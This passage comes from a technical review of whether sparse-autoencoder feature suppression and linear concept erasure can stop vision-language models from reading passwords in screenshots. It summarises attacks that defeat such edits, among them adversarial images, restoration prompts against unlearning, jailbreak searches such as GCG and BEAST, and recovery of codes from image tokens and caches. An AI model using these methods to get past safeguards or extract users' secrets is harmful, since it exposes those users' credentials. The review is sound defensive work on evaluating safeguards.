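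When he instead tried several strengths and chose one by checking the finished images, the object remained in only 17% of them. A classifier recognised the other objects in 99.5% of images, compared with 99.0% before. So an edit can sometimes be made stronger without causing damage, at least for objects in an image generator, but finding how much stronger requires checking the model's output.

### Filling the gap from context

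Even a perfect edit to the password field leaves the rest of the page unchanged. A model that sees a username box, a "Sign in" button and a "Forgot password?" link can reasonably infer a password field between them. If 95% of such pages have one, a model that always assumes the field is there would be right 95% of the time, even with no information about the field itself.

No published experiment tests this on a login form. The nearest evidence is in *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that shows which visual features a model uses for each word of its answer. The paper applies the tool to LLaVA-NeXT and describes three kinds of failure. It gives one example of each and doesn't estimate how common they are.

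In one example, the model said that an elderly person photographed with a walker was sitting. Features for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and when the researchers zeroed them, the answer changed to "standing". The model had evidently relied on something that often goes with a walker rather than on the person's posture. The same reliance on association could lead it to report a password field that the edit had removed.

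Another photograph showed a cup in a gloved hand. The model said that the cup was on a surface, even though a feature for knitted gloves was active. It answered correctly when the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten". So the vector can still contain a concept that the model leaves out of its answer until someone rewords the question, and anyone testing a single wording would count that concept as hidden. However, the new question hinted at the answer, and the model may simply have followed the hint.

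The third image was an optical illusion that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Features for both animals were active, and the model described a duck. When the researchers zeroed the duck features and strengthened the rabbit ones, it described a rabbit. Similarly, if an edit weakens "password field" while "search box" is slightly active, the model could describe a password field as a search box. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the example doesn't show whether zeroing the duck features alone would have been enough.

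To stop the model from inferring that a password field is present, an operator would also have to suppress the username box, the button and the link, and the model could then no longer describe login pages. The model could infer the password's characters from context only if the password is predictable.

### What could make suppression work better

Larger dictionaries are the most obvious improvement, and the evidence for them is mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a feature for both meanings of "bank" that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger dictionary, so an operator can hide one without the other. But absorption also becomes more common as dictionaries grow. In Li's experiments, doubling the number of features at layer 11 of DINOv2 reduced the share of passing pairs from 70% to 41%. Olson and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference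 to how well autoencoders rebuilt unfamiliar images.

Better selection of features has more support. Baker compared four ways of choosing features at the same point in the image generator and searched for the best strength for each. The methods removed the object from between 61.5% and 93.7% of images, while the classifier still recognised at least 98.3% of other objects. The best method, SAeUron, generates images to search for the features and the strength together. It needs about 9,000 times as much computation per concept as Baker's own method, which removed the object from 82.7% of images. The search used the same art styles as the final test, so these results may be a little optimistic.

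Lim and colleagues suggest suppressing groups of features, because a concept may reappear through a related feature after the operator zeroes one. They take the 20 most relevant features for each word of the answer and group those that are active for the same words. In one caption with four topics, zeroing a group removed its topic and kept the others. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose features by testing the effect of zeroing each one, and improved a combined measure of report quality by 5.4% to 17.0% in three models. The features worth suppressing differed more between models than those worth boosting, so an operator would need to select features again for each model.

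Changing how the autoencoder is trained can also help. Mencattini and colleagues raised their detection score from 57.5 to 65.4 by making neighbouring patches share features. The best single feature still scored well below the linear classifier, and they didn't test suppression.

Qin and colleagues avoid reconstruction error by building sparsity into the encoder, but they didn't compare how well their encoder and ordinary CLIP hide a concept.

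Another approach is to reserve a dimension for the concept during training. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) tries this on a tiny network that learns to reproduce colours using a five-dimensional internal vector. The training assigns one dimension to red and pushes other colours away from it. Deleting that dimension raised the error for red from 0 to 0.343, close to the 0.333 expected if the network had no information about which colour to produce. The network could still reproduce colours unrelated to red, but the more similar a colour was to red, the more its error increased.

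In a full-size model, someone would have to decide before training to give passwords their own dimension. Deleting that dimension would probably also affect PINs and passcodes, which an operator might welcome, and the "Forgot password?" link, which a locked-out user needs to find.

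## Does suppression hold against someone trying to defeat it?

The failures described so far happen by accident. An attacker can look for the cases in which an edit fails and use only those, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of how well the edit resists attack. The experiments below involved language models, image generators, image classifiers and robots, and none tested passwords. Ordinary rewording defeated suppression only occasionally, while inputs designed to defeat it often succeeded. Someone who has the model's weights can switch the edit off.

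### A user who rephrases the question

If a vision encoder never receives the question, as in LLaVA, rewording the question can't undo an edit to the encoder's output. Rewording can only elicit information that the edit failed to remove, which is probably what happened when SAUCE was tested with questions in Chinese. An edit that also applies to the tokens of the question and the answer, like Steinberg and Gal's, is more vulnerable to rewording because the wording can affect how much the edit removes.

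Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, tested whether rewording prompts weakens an edit to a model that generates images from text. This is only an analogy, since the concept comes from the user's prompt and not from a picture. They used SAEParate, their own autoencoder method, to stop the model from drawing certain combinations, such as dogs in a cartoon style. The edit succeeded 86.2% of the time with the standard prompts and 81.3% of the time with paraphrases, synonyms and everyday descriptions of the style. Failures therefore rose by about a third, although nobody had chosen the new wordings to defeat the edit.

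*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind SAUCE) examined the features themselves in three language models (Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion). For each text, another model wrote 50 versions with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, about 30% of the most active features dropped out of that group. However, none of the features the researchers had singled out, the strongest and weakest for each text, switched on or off.

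In a language model, a strongly active "password" feature would therefore probably survive casual rewording, but a weakly active one might not. A small password field in a large screenshot may activate its feature only weakly.

### An author who alters the image

Someone who controls part of an image can try to keep the "password" feature from activating, so that zeroing the feature has no effect. The backbone may still receive the password through other features.

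Li and colleagues showed that this kind of evasion is often possible in language models. They replaced or added a single token, searching for the one with the largest effect on the autoencoder. In their main results, from layer 30 of the larger Gemma model, they could switch more than 60% of the selected features on or off. They succeeded in about 90% of attempts to turn a feature off. They consistently failed only when they tried to turn on the least active features, many of which probably never activate on any text.

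These rates are averages over changes at every position in the text, so an attacker who picked the best position would do at least as well. Li and colleagues also ran everything on one GPU and expect more computing power to make the attacks stronger.

Altering the texts barely changed what linear classifiers could detect in the model's own vectors. The researchers trained these classifiers to recognise broad properties, such as whether a text was a harmful request or business news. After the attacks, the share of texts in which a classifier missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in four of twelve tests it did not rise. This is especially bad for suppression, because the feature stops activating while the vector still carries the information.

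This evidence has two gaps, though. The classifiers tested for a general property of the text, not the specific concept behind each feature, so the concept may sometimes have disappeared along with the feature. Li and colleagues also didn't suppress anything, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model would still mention a concept after its feature was switched off.

An attacker could also make a web page activate the "password field" feature without containing a password field, and the edit would then distort the model's description of a harmless page.

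#### Does the result carry over to images?

An attacker can make more unnoticed changes to an image than to a sentence. Li and colleagues could change one token, and a reader would usually notice the change. LLaVA-1.5 takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels with three colour values each, or 338,688 numbers, and an attacker can change every one by an amount too small to see.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, explain how such changes can affect a feature. When feature directions overlap, reading off feature $j$ from the vector $h$ gives

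$$w_j \cdot h = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i \,(w_j \cdot w_i),$$

where $f_j$ is the feature's own strength and the sum is interference from the others. This interference is usually small, but an altered image can activate combinations of features that never occur naturally.

In the made-up login page from earlier, "password field" has a strength of 3 and a reading of 4.2. Suppose an alteration raises the strength of "search box" from 0 to 4. The two features' directions have a dot product of −0.6, so the reading for "password field" falls to 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8. If the autoencoder treats the feature as active only above 2, it now treats "password field" as inactive, although its strength is still 3.

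Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small networks where they could control the amount of overlap. The most damaging changes found by a search closely matched those predicted from the feature directions (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). Under attack, the network classified 98.7% of inputs correctly when two concepts shared two dimensions, but only 11.1% when eight concepts shared them. The researchers consider overlap sufficient to cause vulnerability, but not the only cause.

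They also report a preliminary test on a version of CLIP. They took images with small alterations that made CLIP choose the wrong label, and passed CLIP's internal vectors through an autoencoder at one of four layers. CLIP then labelled only 1% to 11% of the images correctly, whereas random noise left its accuracy at 98%. The autoencoder evidently let most of the harmful alteration through, even though nobody had designed it to get past the autoencoder. But the attack targeted CLIP's label rather than a chosen feature, so the test is only indirect evidence about switching off "password".

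*Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) comes closer to that question by studying image classifiers that predict named concepts. It finds that minor noise can drastically change the concept predictions, whether or not the final label changes. This resembles the pattern in language models, where individual concepts changed while the overall content did not. However, the concepts in these classifiers are not autoencoder features.

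Some evidence suggests that sparsity can help a model resist attack. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), small image classifiers built on sparse components stayed accurate under pixel changes that made the dense version collapse. But "sparse" there refers to a form of principal component analysis in which each component depends on only a few inputs, so small changes across the whole image can't all add up in one component. That protection may not carry over to CLIP, where a feature deep inside the model can depend on every pixel.

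The result for language models probably carries over to images, where the attack may even be easier. This is clearest for an attacker who controls the whole image and has the model or a similar one. Keeping the weights secret does not reliably prevent the attack. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) cites a study in which altered images fooled GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025, in nearly every attempt.

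An attacker who controls the whole image usually knows the password already. The more realistic threat is a hostile web page where the browser fills in a password. The attacker controls the page's fonts, colours and images but not the password's pixels. The model's software also shrinks the screenshot, which may blur fine alterations. Because the vision encoder mixes information between patches, alterations elsewhere on the page could still weaken the feature, but none of these experiments tested how well that works.

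### Restoration tests on image generators

The most informative numbers on how an autoencoder edit holds up under direct attack come from image generators, which again serve as an analogy for vision-language models. The method in *SAeUron* (2025), which did best in Baker's comparison, selects features and makes them negative in much the same way as SAUCE. SAEParate uses the same edit but trains the autoencoder with an extra term that pushes different concepts onto different features.

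Kim and colleagues used two existing tests, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell, to see whether specially constructed prompts could bring back objects that the two methods had removed. The table gives the share of cases in which the object stayed out of the image.

| Test | SAeUron, before | SAeUron, after | SAEParate, before | SAEParate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 83.7% | 34.2% | 94.9% | 49.7% |
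| Ring-A-Bell | 82.0% | 79.9% | 93.6% | 92.8% |

Ring-A-Bell hardly affected either method, but UnlearnDiffAtk restored the object often enough to make both unreliable. UnlearnDiffAtk was probably more effective because it adapts its prompts using feedback from the model under attack, while Ring-A-Bell works from a general representation of the concept. An operator who had run only Ring-A-Bell would have concluded that SAeUron was almost immune to attack.

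SAEParate did better than SAeUron before and after both tests, so separating the concepts helped. But UnlearnDiffAtk raised SAEParate's failure rate about tenfold, from 5.1% to 50.3%, and SAeUron's about fourfold, from 16.3% to 65.8%. A low failure rate on ordinary prompts therefore did not mean a low failure rate under attack.

The shared edit may contribute to the problem. According to Kim and colleagues, it changes a feature only where the feature's activity is above average. This protects images that have little to do with the concept, but leaves weak traces of the concept unchanged. The edit also adds back the reconstruction error, which may contain part of the concept.

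Restoring a suppressed concept in an image generator is only partly analogous to extracting a password from a vision-language model. An image generator has already learned what a dog looks like, so an attacker only has to trigger that knowledge. A vision-language model has no stored copy of a password such as Tulip-4471 and must read the characters from the image. The restoration tests are therefore better evidence of whether an attacker can get a model to say that an image contains a password than of whether the attacker can get it to transcribe the password.

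### When an autoencoder gets in the attacker's way

Autoencoders can also make a model harder to attack. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted one into each of six language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The autoencoder rebuilt the vector at one layer without suppressing any features, and the rest of the model worked from the rebuilt version.

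Saiyed and colleagues used GCG and BEAST, two automated methods that search for text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. They ran both searches on the model with the autoencoder in place. GCG's median success rate was 19.05% with the autoencoder, compared with 55.0% for the original models. BEAST's was 9.7%, compared with 19.35%.

Attacks also transferred less often between models with autoencoders. A GCG attack prepared on one original model worked on another 8.75% of the time, compared with 2.65% between models with autoencoders. For BEAST, the rates were 15.25% and 5.35%.

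The size of the effect depended on the autoencoder's number of active features and its layer. In Gemma 2 9B, attacks prepared on the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time against an autoencoder with about 11 active features, but 21.2% of the time against one with about 310. They also succeeded 0.9% of the time against an autoencoder at layer 5, but 51.4% of the time against one at layer 35. With early placement, however, the model complied with 12.2% of harmful requests even without an attack.

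The measured effect also depends on which automatic judge scores the answers. On a separate collection of ready-made attack prompts, the autoencoder lowered the average attack success rate from 23.2% to 16.0% under one judge and only from 44.8% to 41.4% under another. A third judge's scores showed no meaningful difference.

#### Suppressing the attack itself

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, used suppression to defend models that control robots by turning camera images and an instruction into movements. An attacker can use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make the robot move wrongly. They found an autoencoder feature that became active when the patch was in view. They also trained a linear classifier to detect the patch from the model's internal vectors, and weakened the feature only when the classifier detected the patch.

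The table shows how often one of the two models, π0.5, completed its task. Each figure comes from 500 simulated runs.

| Condition | No defence | Suppression after an alarm | Constant suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| Patch appears 3 times | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| Patch appears 10 times | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |

The largest gain in success rate, from 26.0% to 32.4%, recovered less than a quarter of the drop caused by the patch. The gains in the other settings, including both settings with the second model, SmolVLA, were 2.4 points or less and could be due to chance. When the researchers replaced the classifier with perfect knowledge of when the patch was present, π0.5 succeeded in 29.2% of runs in the hardest setting. Perfect detection should not do worse than the classifier, so differences of a few points may well be noise.

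Constant suppression did much clearer damage, lowering π0.5's success rate by 19.2 points when there was no patch. A password filter that is always on carries the same kind of risk, though how much damage it did would depend on the feature.

The operator of a vision-language model could also use sparse features to reject altered images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* tests this on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Altered images activated a distinctive set of features, and a detector that combined three layers usually kept both precision and recall above 90% when the kind of picture changed, such as from everyday photographs to medical images. A single-layer detector could do much worse on a new kind of attack.

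In the same experiments, altered and unaltered images had almost the same reconstruction error, so the error check that Chatzoudis and colleagues use to skip unfamiliar images would probably miss this kind of attack.

#### Why both results can be true

Li and colleagues found autoencoder features easy to manipulate, while Saiyed and colleagues found that autoencoders make models harder to manipulate, but the attackers in the two studies had different goals. Li and colleagues' attacker only had to push one feature across its threshold. Saiyed and colleagues' attackers had to make the whole model produce a harmful answer, so their text still had to have the right effect on every later layer after the autoencoder had rebuilt the vector. Rebuilding discards detail that an attack may depend on. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search for an effective attack made less progress with the autoencoder in place,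 ending with a loss 31% higher than without it.

The robot experiment fits this explanation. The defender suppressed a feature that the attack activated, and the attacker did not try to avoid activating it. Horiba and colleagues tested one type of patch and left unseen attacks to future work. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for a patch that disrupts the robot without activating the feature or setting off the alarm.

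To defeat a password filter, an attacker only needs to keep one feature inactive while the password passes through the autoencoder. This is easier than forcing a complicated behaviour through it, which an attacker must do when hiding instructions in an image, such as an order to copy a password into a form. The autoencoder might interfere with this second kind of attack.

This protection also depends on discarding what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If the operator adds that part back, as Stevens and colleagues do, a vector with no edited features comes out unchanged, $\hat{x} + (x - \hat{x}) = x$, and the protection is lost. Even if the operator discards it, the protection may be weaker for images, since the autoencoders in the CLIP test corrected at most 11% of altered images.

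### A holder of the weights

Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave out an edit applied at run time. Kim and colleagues list this as an advantage because an operator can remove the edit when it is no longer needed. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, see it as a weakness because the knowledge the edit hides stays in the model's parameters. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, say that making removed content hard to recover is an open problem and that some edits that need no training are easy to reverse.

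CRISP writes the suppression into the weights instead. It uses an autoencoder to find features that are much more active on unwanted texts than on similar harmless ones. It then fine-tunes the language model so that those features stay mostly inactive on the unwanted texts, while its vectors for the harmless ones change as little as possible. After training, the model no longer needs the autoencoder, so an attacker has no separate suppression step to skip.

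Ashuach and colleagues tested suppression on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68.29% to 30.93%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its accuracy on ordinary biology questions fell only from 76.81% to 74.13%. These scores don't show whether someone could restore the suppressed knowledge by training the model further.

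Writing the edit into the weights would do less for passwords than for the knowledge CRISP targets, because that knowledge is stored in the model, while a password on a screenshot is in the image. Someone who has the image can read the password or give the image to another model. Someone who has only the stored image tokens needs a compatible backbone, but can download the unedited original if the operator built the system from an open model. In that case, a permanent edit to the backbone would protect no better against that person than a run-time edit.

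## Is the password still present inside the model after its concept is removed?

A model can leave a password out of its answer while its internal vectors still encode every character. This matters when the vectors remain available after the model answers, for instance because a company stores image tokens to avoid processing the same screenshot twice, or a phone computes them and sends them to a server.

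A vector $h$ contains no information about a secret $S$ if its distribution is the same whatever the secret is:

$$p(h \mid S = s) = p(h) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

If an edit removes all information about the password from the vector, nobody who has the vector can do better than guess. Zeroing a feature doesn't guarantee this. Concept erasure researchers look for edits that do, but the edits they understand best protect only against linear classifiers, which use a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector.

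### What linear erasure guarantees

A set of vectors "linearly guards" a concept if, under any convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept can beat one that always gives the same answer. Convex losses include the ones normally used to train classifiers. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) proves that vectors linearly guard a concept exactly when their average is the same for every value of the concept. Equal averages are enough because a linear predictor's average output for a group of vectors equals its output for the group's average vector. The predictor's average output is then the same for every group, and any variation around that average can only increase a convex loss.

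LEACE is also the name of the edit that equalises the averages. For a yes/no concept, let $\mu$ be the average vector, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the vectors and $c$ the covariance of each number in the vector with the concept. The formula then reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c}\; c .$$

The fraction estimates how strongly the concept is present in $x$, and the edit subtracts $c$ scaled by that amount. Among all edits that apply one matrix and add a constant, this one makes the averages equal with the smallest mean squared change. The directions that Steinberg and Gal projected out to weaken reading don't necessarily meet the equal-averages condition, so the theorem doesn't cover their edit.

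Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on vectors that the language model BERT produced from short biographies. Linear classifiers could no longer predict the person's gender better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### A secret stored more than once

Suppose $S$ is +1 if a password contains a digit and −1 if it doesn't, with equal probability. The model's vector has two features. Feature $u$ equals $S$ exactly, and feature $v$ equals $S/2$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. An operator finds $u$ and sets it to zero.

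Someone with the edited vector can guess $S$ from the sign of $v$. The guess is wrong only if the noise exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction, so it is right with probability $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Now suppose the vector has ten features like $v$, each with independent noise. Averaging them shrinks the noise to $0.5/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.16$, and the guess is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{10})$, over 99.9%. Each feature would look like a mediocre password feature on its own, so an operator who picks only the strongest could easily miss them all. In a real model the noise would probably be correlated, so ten features would help the reader less.

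LEACE handles this case perfectly. With $u$ and one copy of $v$, the covariance with $S$ is $c = (1, 0.5)$, and the formula gives

$$r(u, v) = (0,\; v - u/2).$$

Since $v - u/2$ is pure noise, no reader can recover anything about $S$ from it. The same is true with ten copies. Deleting $u$ failed because the operator edited only one feature and left in place the others that vary with the secret. To avoid this, LEACE needs example vectors labelled with the value of $S$.

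### A secret that LEACE can't find

Let $a$ and $b$ be independent random signs. The vector is $(a, b)$ and the secret is their product, $S = ab$.

| a | b | S |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |

The average vector is (0, 0) whether $S$ is +1 or −1. Because the averages already match, LEACE leaves the vector unchanged. A linear classifier trained in the usual way also learns nothing about $S$ from the vector, but multiplying its two numbers recovers $S$ every time.

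(Even a linear rule can do something here. Answering +1 only when $a + b$ is above 1 gives the right answer in three of the four rows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the share of right answers is not a convex loss.)

The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear readers too. Two ReLU units are enough to compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b) - 1 = S,$$

after which the secret is an ordinary linear feature again. Erasing a concept at one layer therefore doesn't keep it out of the next.

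Belrose and colleagues deal with later layers by applying LEACE at every one. They fit each edit on vectors that the earlier edits have already changed, because edits fitted separately on the original model may fail when combined. When they erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. Some damage was inevitable because a model needs grammar to predict text. An operator who tries to erase reading from a model that works with documents should expect the same problem.

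*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that even a linear classifier's predictions can leak the guarded concept if the classifier has more than two classes and was trained on guarded vectors for another task. A language backbone picks each token of its answer with a linear classifier that has one class for every token in its vocabulary.

### How much nonlinear readers recover in practice

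Ordinary image vectors leak in much the same way as the artificial example of the product of two signs. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to try to erase attributes such as smiling from the vectors that CLIP and three other encoders produce for photographs of faces. They measured how well an attacker could rank faces with the attribute above faces without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

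On the images used to fit the edit, a linear reader scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new images, linear readers scored slightly above 0.5 (0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder) because averages estimated from one sample don't exactly match those of another. A small neural network scored 0.863 to 0.903, so an operator who tested only linear readers would have wrongly concluded that the attribute was almost gone.

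Stronger methods exist, but their guarantees are harder to rely on. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reduces the accuracy of some readers to near chance. Recovery gets harder as the method keeps fewer dimensions, so stronger protection also removes more of the other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee against nonlinear readers for vectors that are statistically independent of the concept, but a trained network may only approximate that independence. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear reader while preserving the rest of the vector, unless the editor knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a vector could hold the concept in encrypted form, and an editor who can't decrypt it wouldn't know what to remove.

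### Erasing "password" without erasing the characters

LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes/no concept such as "this image shows a password". The vectors in the backbone of Qwen3-VL-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so at least 4,095 remain. Linear classifiers might therefore be unable to detect whether an image shows a password but still be able to distinguish the password Tulip-4471 from Tulip-4472.

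Removing the password's characters themselves would take many more directions. Each of the ten positions can hold any of 95 keyboard characters, which takes up to 94 directions to remove, so the whole password could take 940. That is nearly a quarter of the vector's dimensions, even if we generously assume that the password is always stored in the same vector and format. The edit would probably also remove much of the other text on the page.

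Another difficulty is that passwords mostly appear on login pages, which the operator wants the model to keep recognising. He and colleagues prove that when two concepts are associated in this way, no edit can hide "password" from linear readers both across all images and within each kind of page while also preserving the linear signal for "login page".

The test used chest X-rays. The vectors were supposed to reveal whether a patient had a collapsed lung but not whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.771 at ranking patients by whether they had a tube, down from 0.870 before the edit. The edit also lowered a linear classifier's score for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A version of LEACE that erases the tube separately within each diagnosis recovered most of that loss, but the attacker still scored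 0.767. Another published method, which subtracts the average effect of the tube, made the attacker's small neural network more accurate than it was on the unedited vectors.

### Access codes recovered from image tokens

These experiments concern yes/no attributes. The closest measured case to a password is an attempt by Zhou, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, to recover five-character access codes from image tokens. The codes appeared on computer-generated pages, and none of the test codes had appeared in training. The attacker had neither the image nor the model's weights when reading the tokens.

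| Model | Vision encoder | Codes recovered exactly | Characters correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuyu | No | 46 of 48 | 99.2% |
| Gemma 4 | No | 42 of 48 | 96.3% |
| InternVL | Yes | 0 of 48 | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 0 of 48 | 5.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | 0 of 48 | 4.6% |

According to Google's *Gemma 4 12B the developer guide*, other sizes of Gemma 4 have vision encoders with 150 or 550 million parameters, unlike the 12B version.

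For the two models without an encoder, this is strong evidence that the tokens contain the characters, because an attack can't recover a random code from data that lack it. The attack still recovered 15 of 24 codes from Gemma 4 when similar-looking codes appeared elsewhere on the page.

Image content is also exposed through the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token so that the model needn't compute them again. Companies often keep this cache between turns of a conversation. Zhou and colleagues reconstructed images from the cache of Gemma 4's first layer and compared their edges with those of the originals. The correlation was 0.42 at the first layer and fell to 0.15 by layer 12. When they shuffled the token positions, the first-layer correlation was 0.0045. They report recovering image structure, not codes, but the first layer computes its cache from the image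 tokens, so it may well hold the codes too.

The cache is a particular problem for suppression in the middle of the backbone. An edit that starts at layer 16 leaves the caches of all earlier layers unchanged. The model might then be unable to read out a password, but anyone with access to those caches could still try to recover it.

Two simple defences did little to stop the attack. In a smaller test on Gemma 4, it recovered 21 of 24 codes with no defence, 18 after random noise was added to the tokens, and 19 after each value was rounded to 3 bits. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The attacker had retrained on the altered tokens, as a real attacker could. The noise was only a tenth of the tokens' standard deviation, so stronger noise might work better, though it would also make the model perform somewhat worse.

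Merging neighbouring tokens, which reduced the grid from 12 by 22 to 6 by 11, stopped the attacker from recovering any codes, though the attacker still got 7.5% of the characters right. Zhou and colleagues don't report how well the model could read from the merged tokens. If merging also makes the text illegible to the model, it has the same drawback as any other way of blocking reading.

### Is the vision encoder a privacy boundary?

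Zhou and colleagues' results support the claim that an encoder makes the characters in an image harder to recover. They go further than these results justify when they conclude that the encoder acts as a privacy boundary because it keeps the meaning of an image and discards the fine detail needed to recover text.

Models with encoders can transcribe text, and their backbones receive the image only as the encoder's vectors. Those vectors must therefore contain any characters the model can copy reliably. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists a score of 96.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B on DocVQA's scanned documents, although context can help the model predict the words.

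Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, removed that help by testing models on pages of random letters. The precision of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has an encoder, fell from 98.1% on ordinary text to 46.9%. The 72-billion-parameter version reached 56.8%. DeepSeek-OCR, which is designed to compress long texts into few image tokens, scored between 19.8% and 61.7%, scoring higher with more tokens. These pages were much denser than a login form. The encoders evidently preserved a good deal of text that could not be guessed, though far from all of it.

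The zero exact matches in the table also do not prove that the code is gone. Random guessing among 36 letters and digits would get about 3% of characters right, so InternVL's 27.9% character accuracy is a substantial leak. If errors are independent, an attacker with that accuracy would recover all five characters with a probability of only $0.279^5 \approx 0.002$, so zero exact matches in 48 attempts would be expected even though the tokens reveal part of the code.

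For Qwen3-VL, one result suggests that the attack missed information in the encoder's vectors. Zhou and colleagues reconstructed photographs from these vectors before and after a step that merges each block of four into one token. The edge correlation was tiny in both cases, but it was higher after merging (0.0213) than before (0.0011). Merging can't add information about the image, so the lower value must partly reflect the decoder's limits.

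The decoder had little data to learn from. Zhou and colleagues trained it on at most 192 pages of codes, while Qwen3-VL's developers used about 30 million images to train their model to read. The study also does not report attacking the additional vectors that Qwen3-VL takes from other layers of its encoder.

It's also possible that some codes really were lost. Qwen3-VL had only 60 image tokens for the photographs, compared with 264 for Gemma 4. If it had similarly few tokens for the code pages, the model itself may have been unable to read them. Asking each model to transcribe the codes would have settled this, but Zhou and colleagues report no such check.

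Encoders differ greatly in how much image detail can be reconstructed from their features. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) finds that even a small DINOv2 encoder preserves enough low-level detail for high-quality reconstruction. With CLIP, *UniLiP* (2025) obtained only blurry images until the researchers retrained the encoder. That fits the result for LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, but a blurry reconstruction doesn't prove that a string is gone. Materzyńska and colleagues could pick the right nonsense string out of 20,000 from CLIP's summary vector in most cases. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) reports better reconstructions from encoders with higher input resolution, so an upgrade that helps a model read small print may also help someone who steals its image tokens reconstruct the image.

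The vectors can reveal what kind of page the user had open even if they reveal none of its characters. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recovered tags and coherent descriptions from compressed image vectors without reconstructing the images.

Zhou and colleagues did not test feature suppression, but one of their experiments suggests that codes could survive it. They reduced each of Gemma 4's image tokens from 3,840 numbers to 1,152 while keeping the full grid, and the attack still recovered 16 of 24 codes. Zeroing one or two features removes far less, especially if the operator adds back the reconstruction error. A feature for the word "password" also probably doesn't carry the code's characters.

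## What must a test show before suppression counts as a security measure?

An average success rate is enough to compare editing methods. SAUCE outperformed the methods it was compared with on this measure, using images that nobody had designed to defeat it. A security claim has to cover someone trying to get a particular secret, and it has to be precise enough for an experiment to refute.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask researchers to state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They also apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which designers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and rely only on secrets that are easy to replace, such as a key. The choice of suppressed features is a poor secret by this standard, because replacing it could mean training a new autoencoder.

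An assistant might search screenshots that its users can't open. A testable claim would be that a user who knows exactly which features the operator suppresses, and who may ask 20 questions about each screenshot, recovers a random ten-character password from fewer than 0.1% of the screenshots. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, written for safeguards against misuse, also start with a stated requirement, the people the safeguard should stop, and the assumptions behind the requirement.

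### How many clean trials are enough?

Even a small leak rate per image makes a leak likely over many images. At 5% per image, the chance of at least one leak over 20 independent images is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$.

A test with no leaks doesn't show that the rate is zero. At a true leak rate of $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

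$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

This approximation is called the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which no patient had a given side effect. Other confidence levels use a different number in place of 0.05, such as 0.01 for 99%.

| Clean trials | Highest leak rate, 95% confidence | Highest leak rate, 99% confidence | Chance of a leak over 20 images at the 95% limit |
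|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% | 70% |
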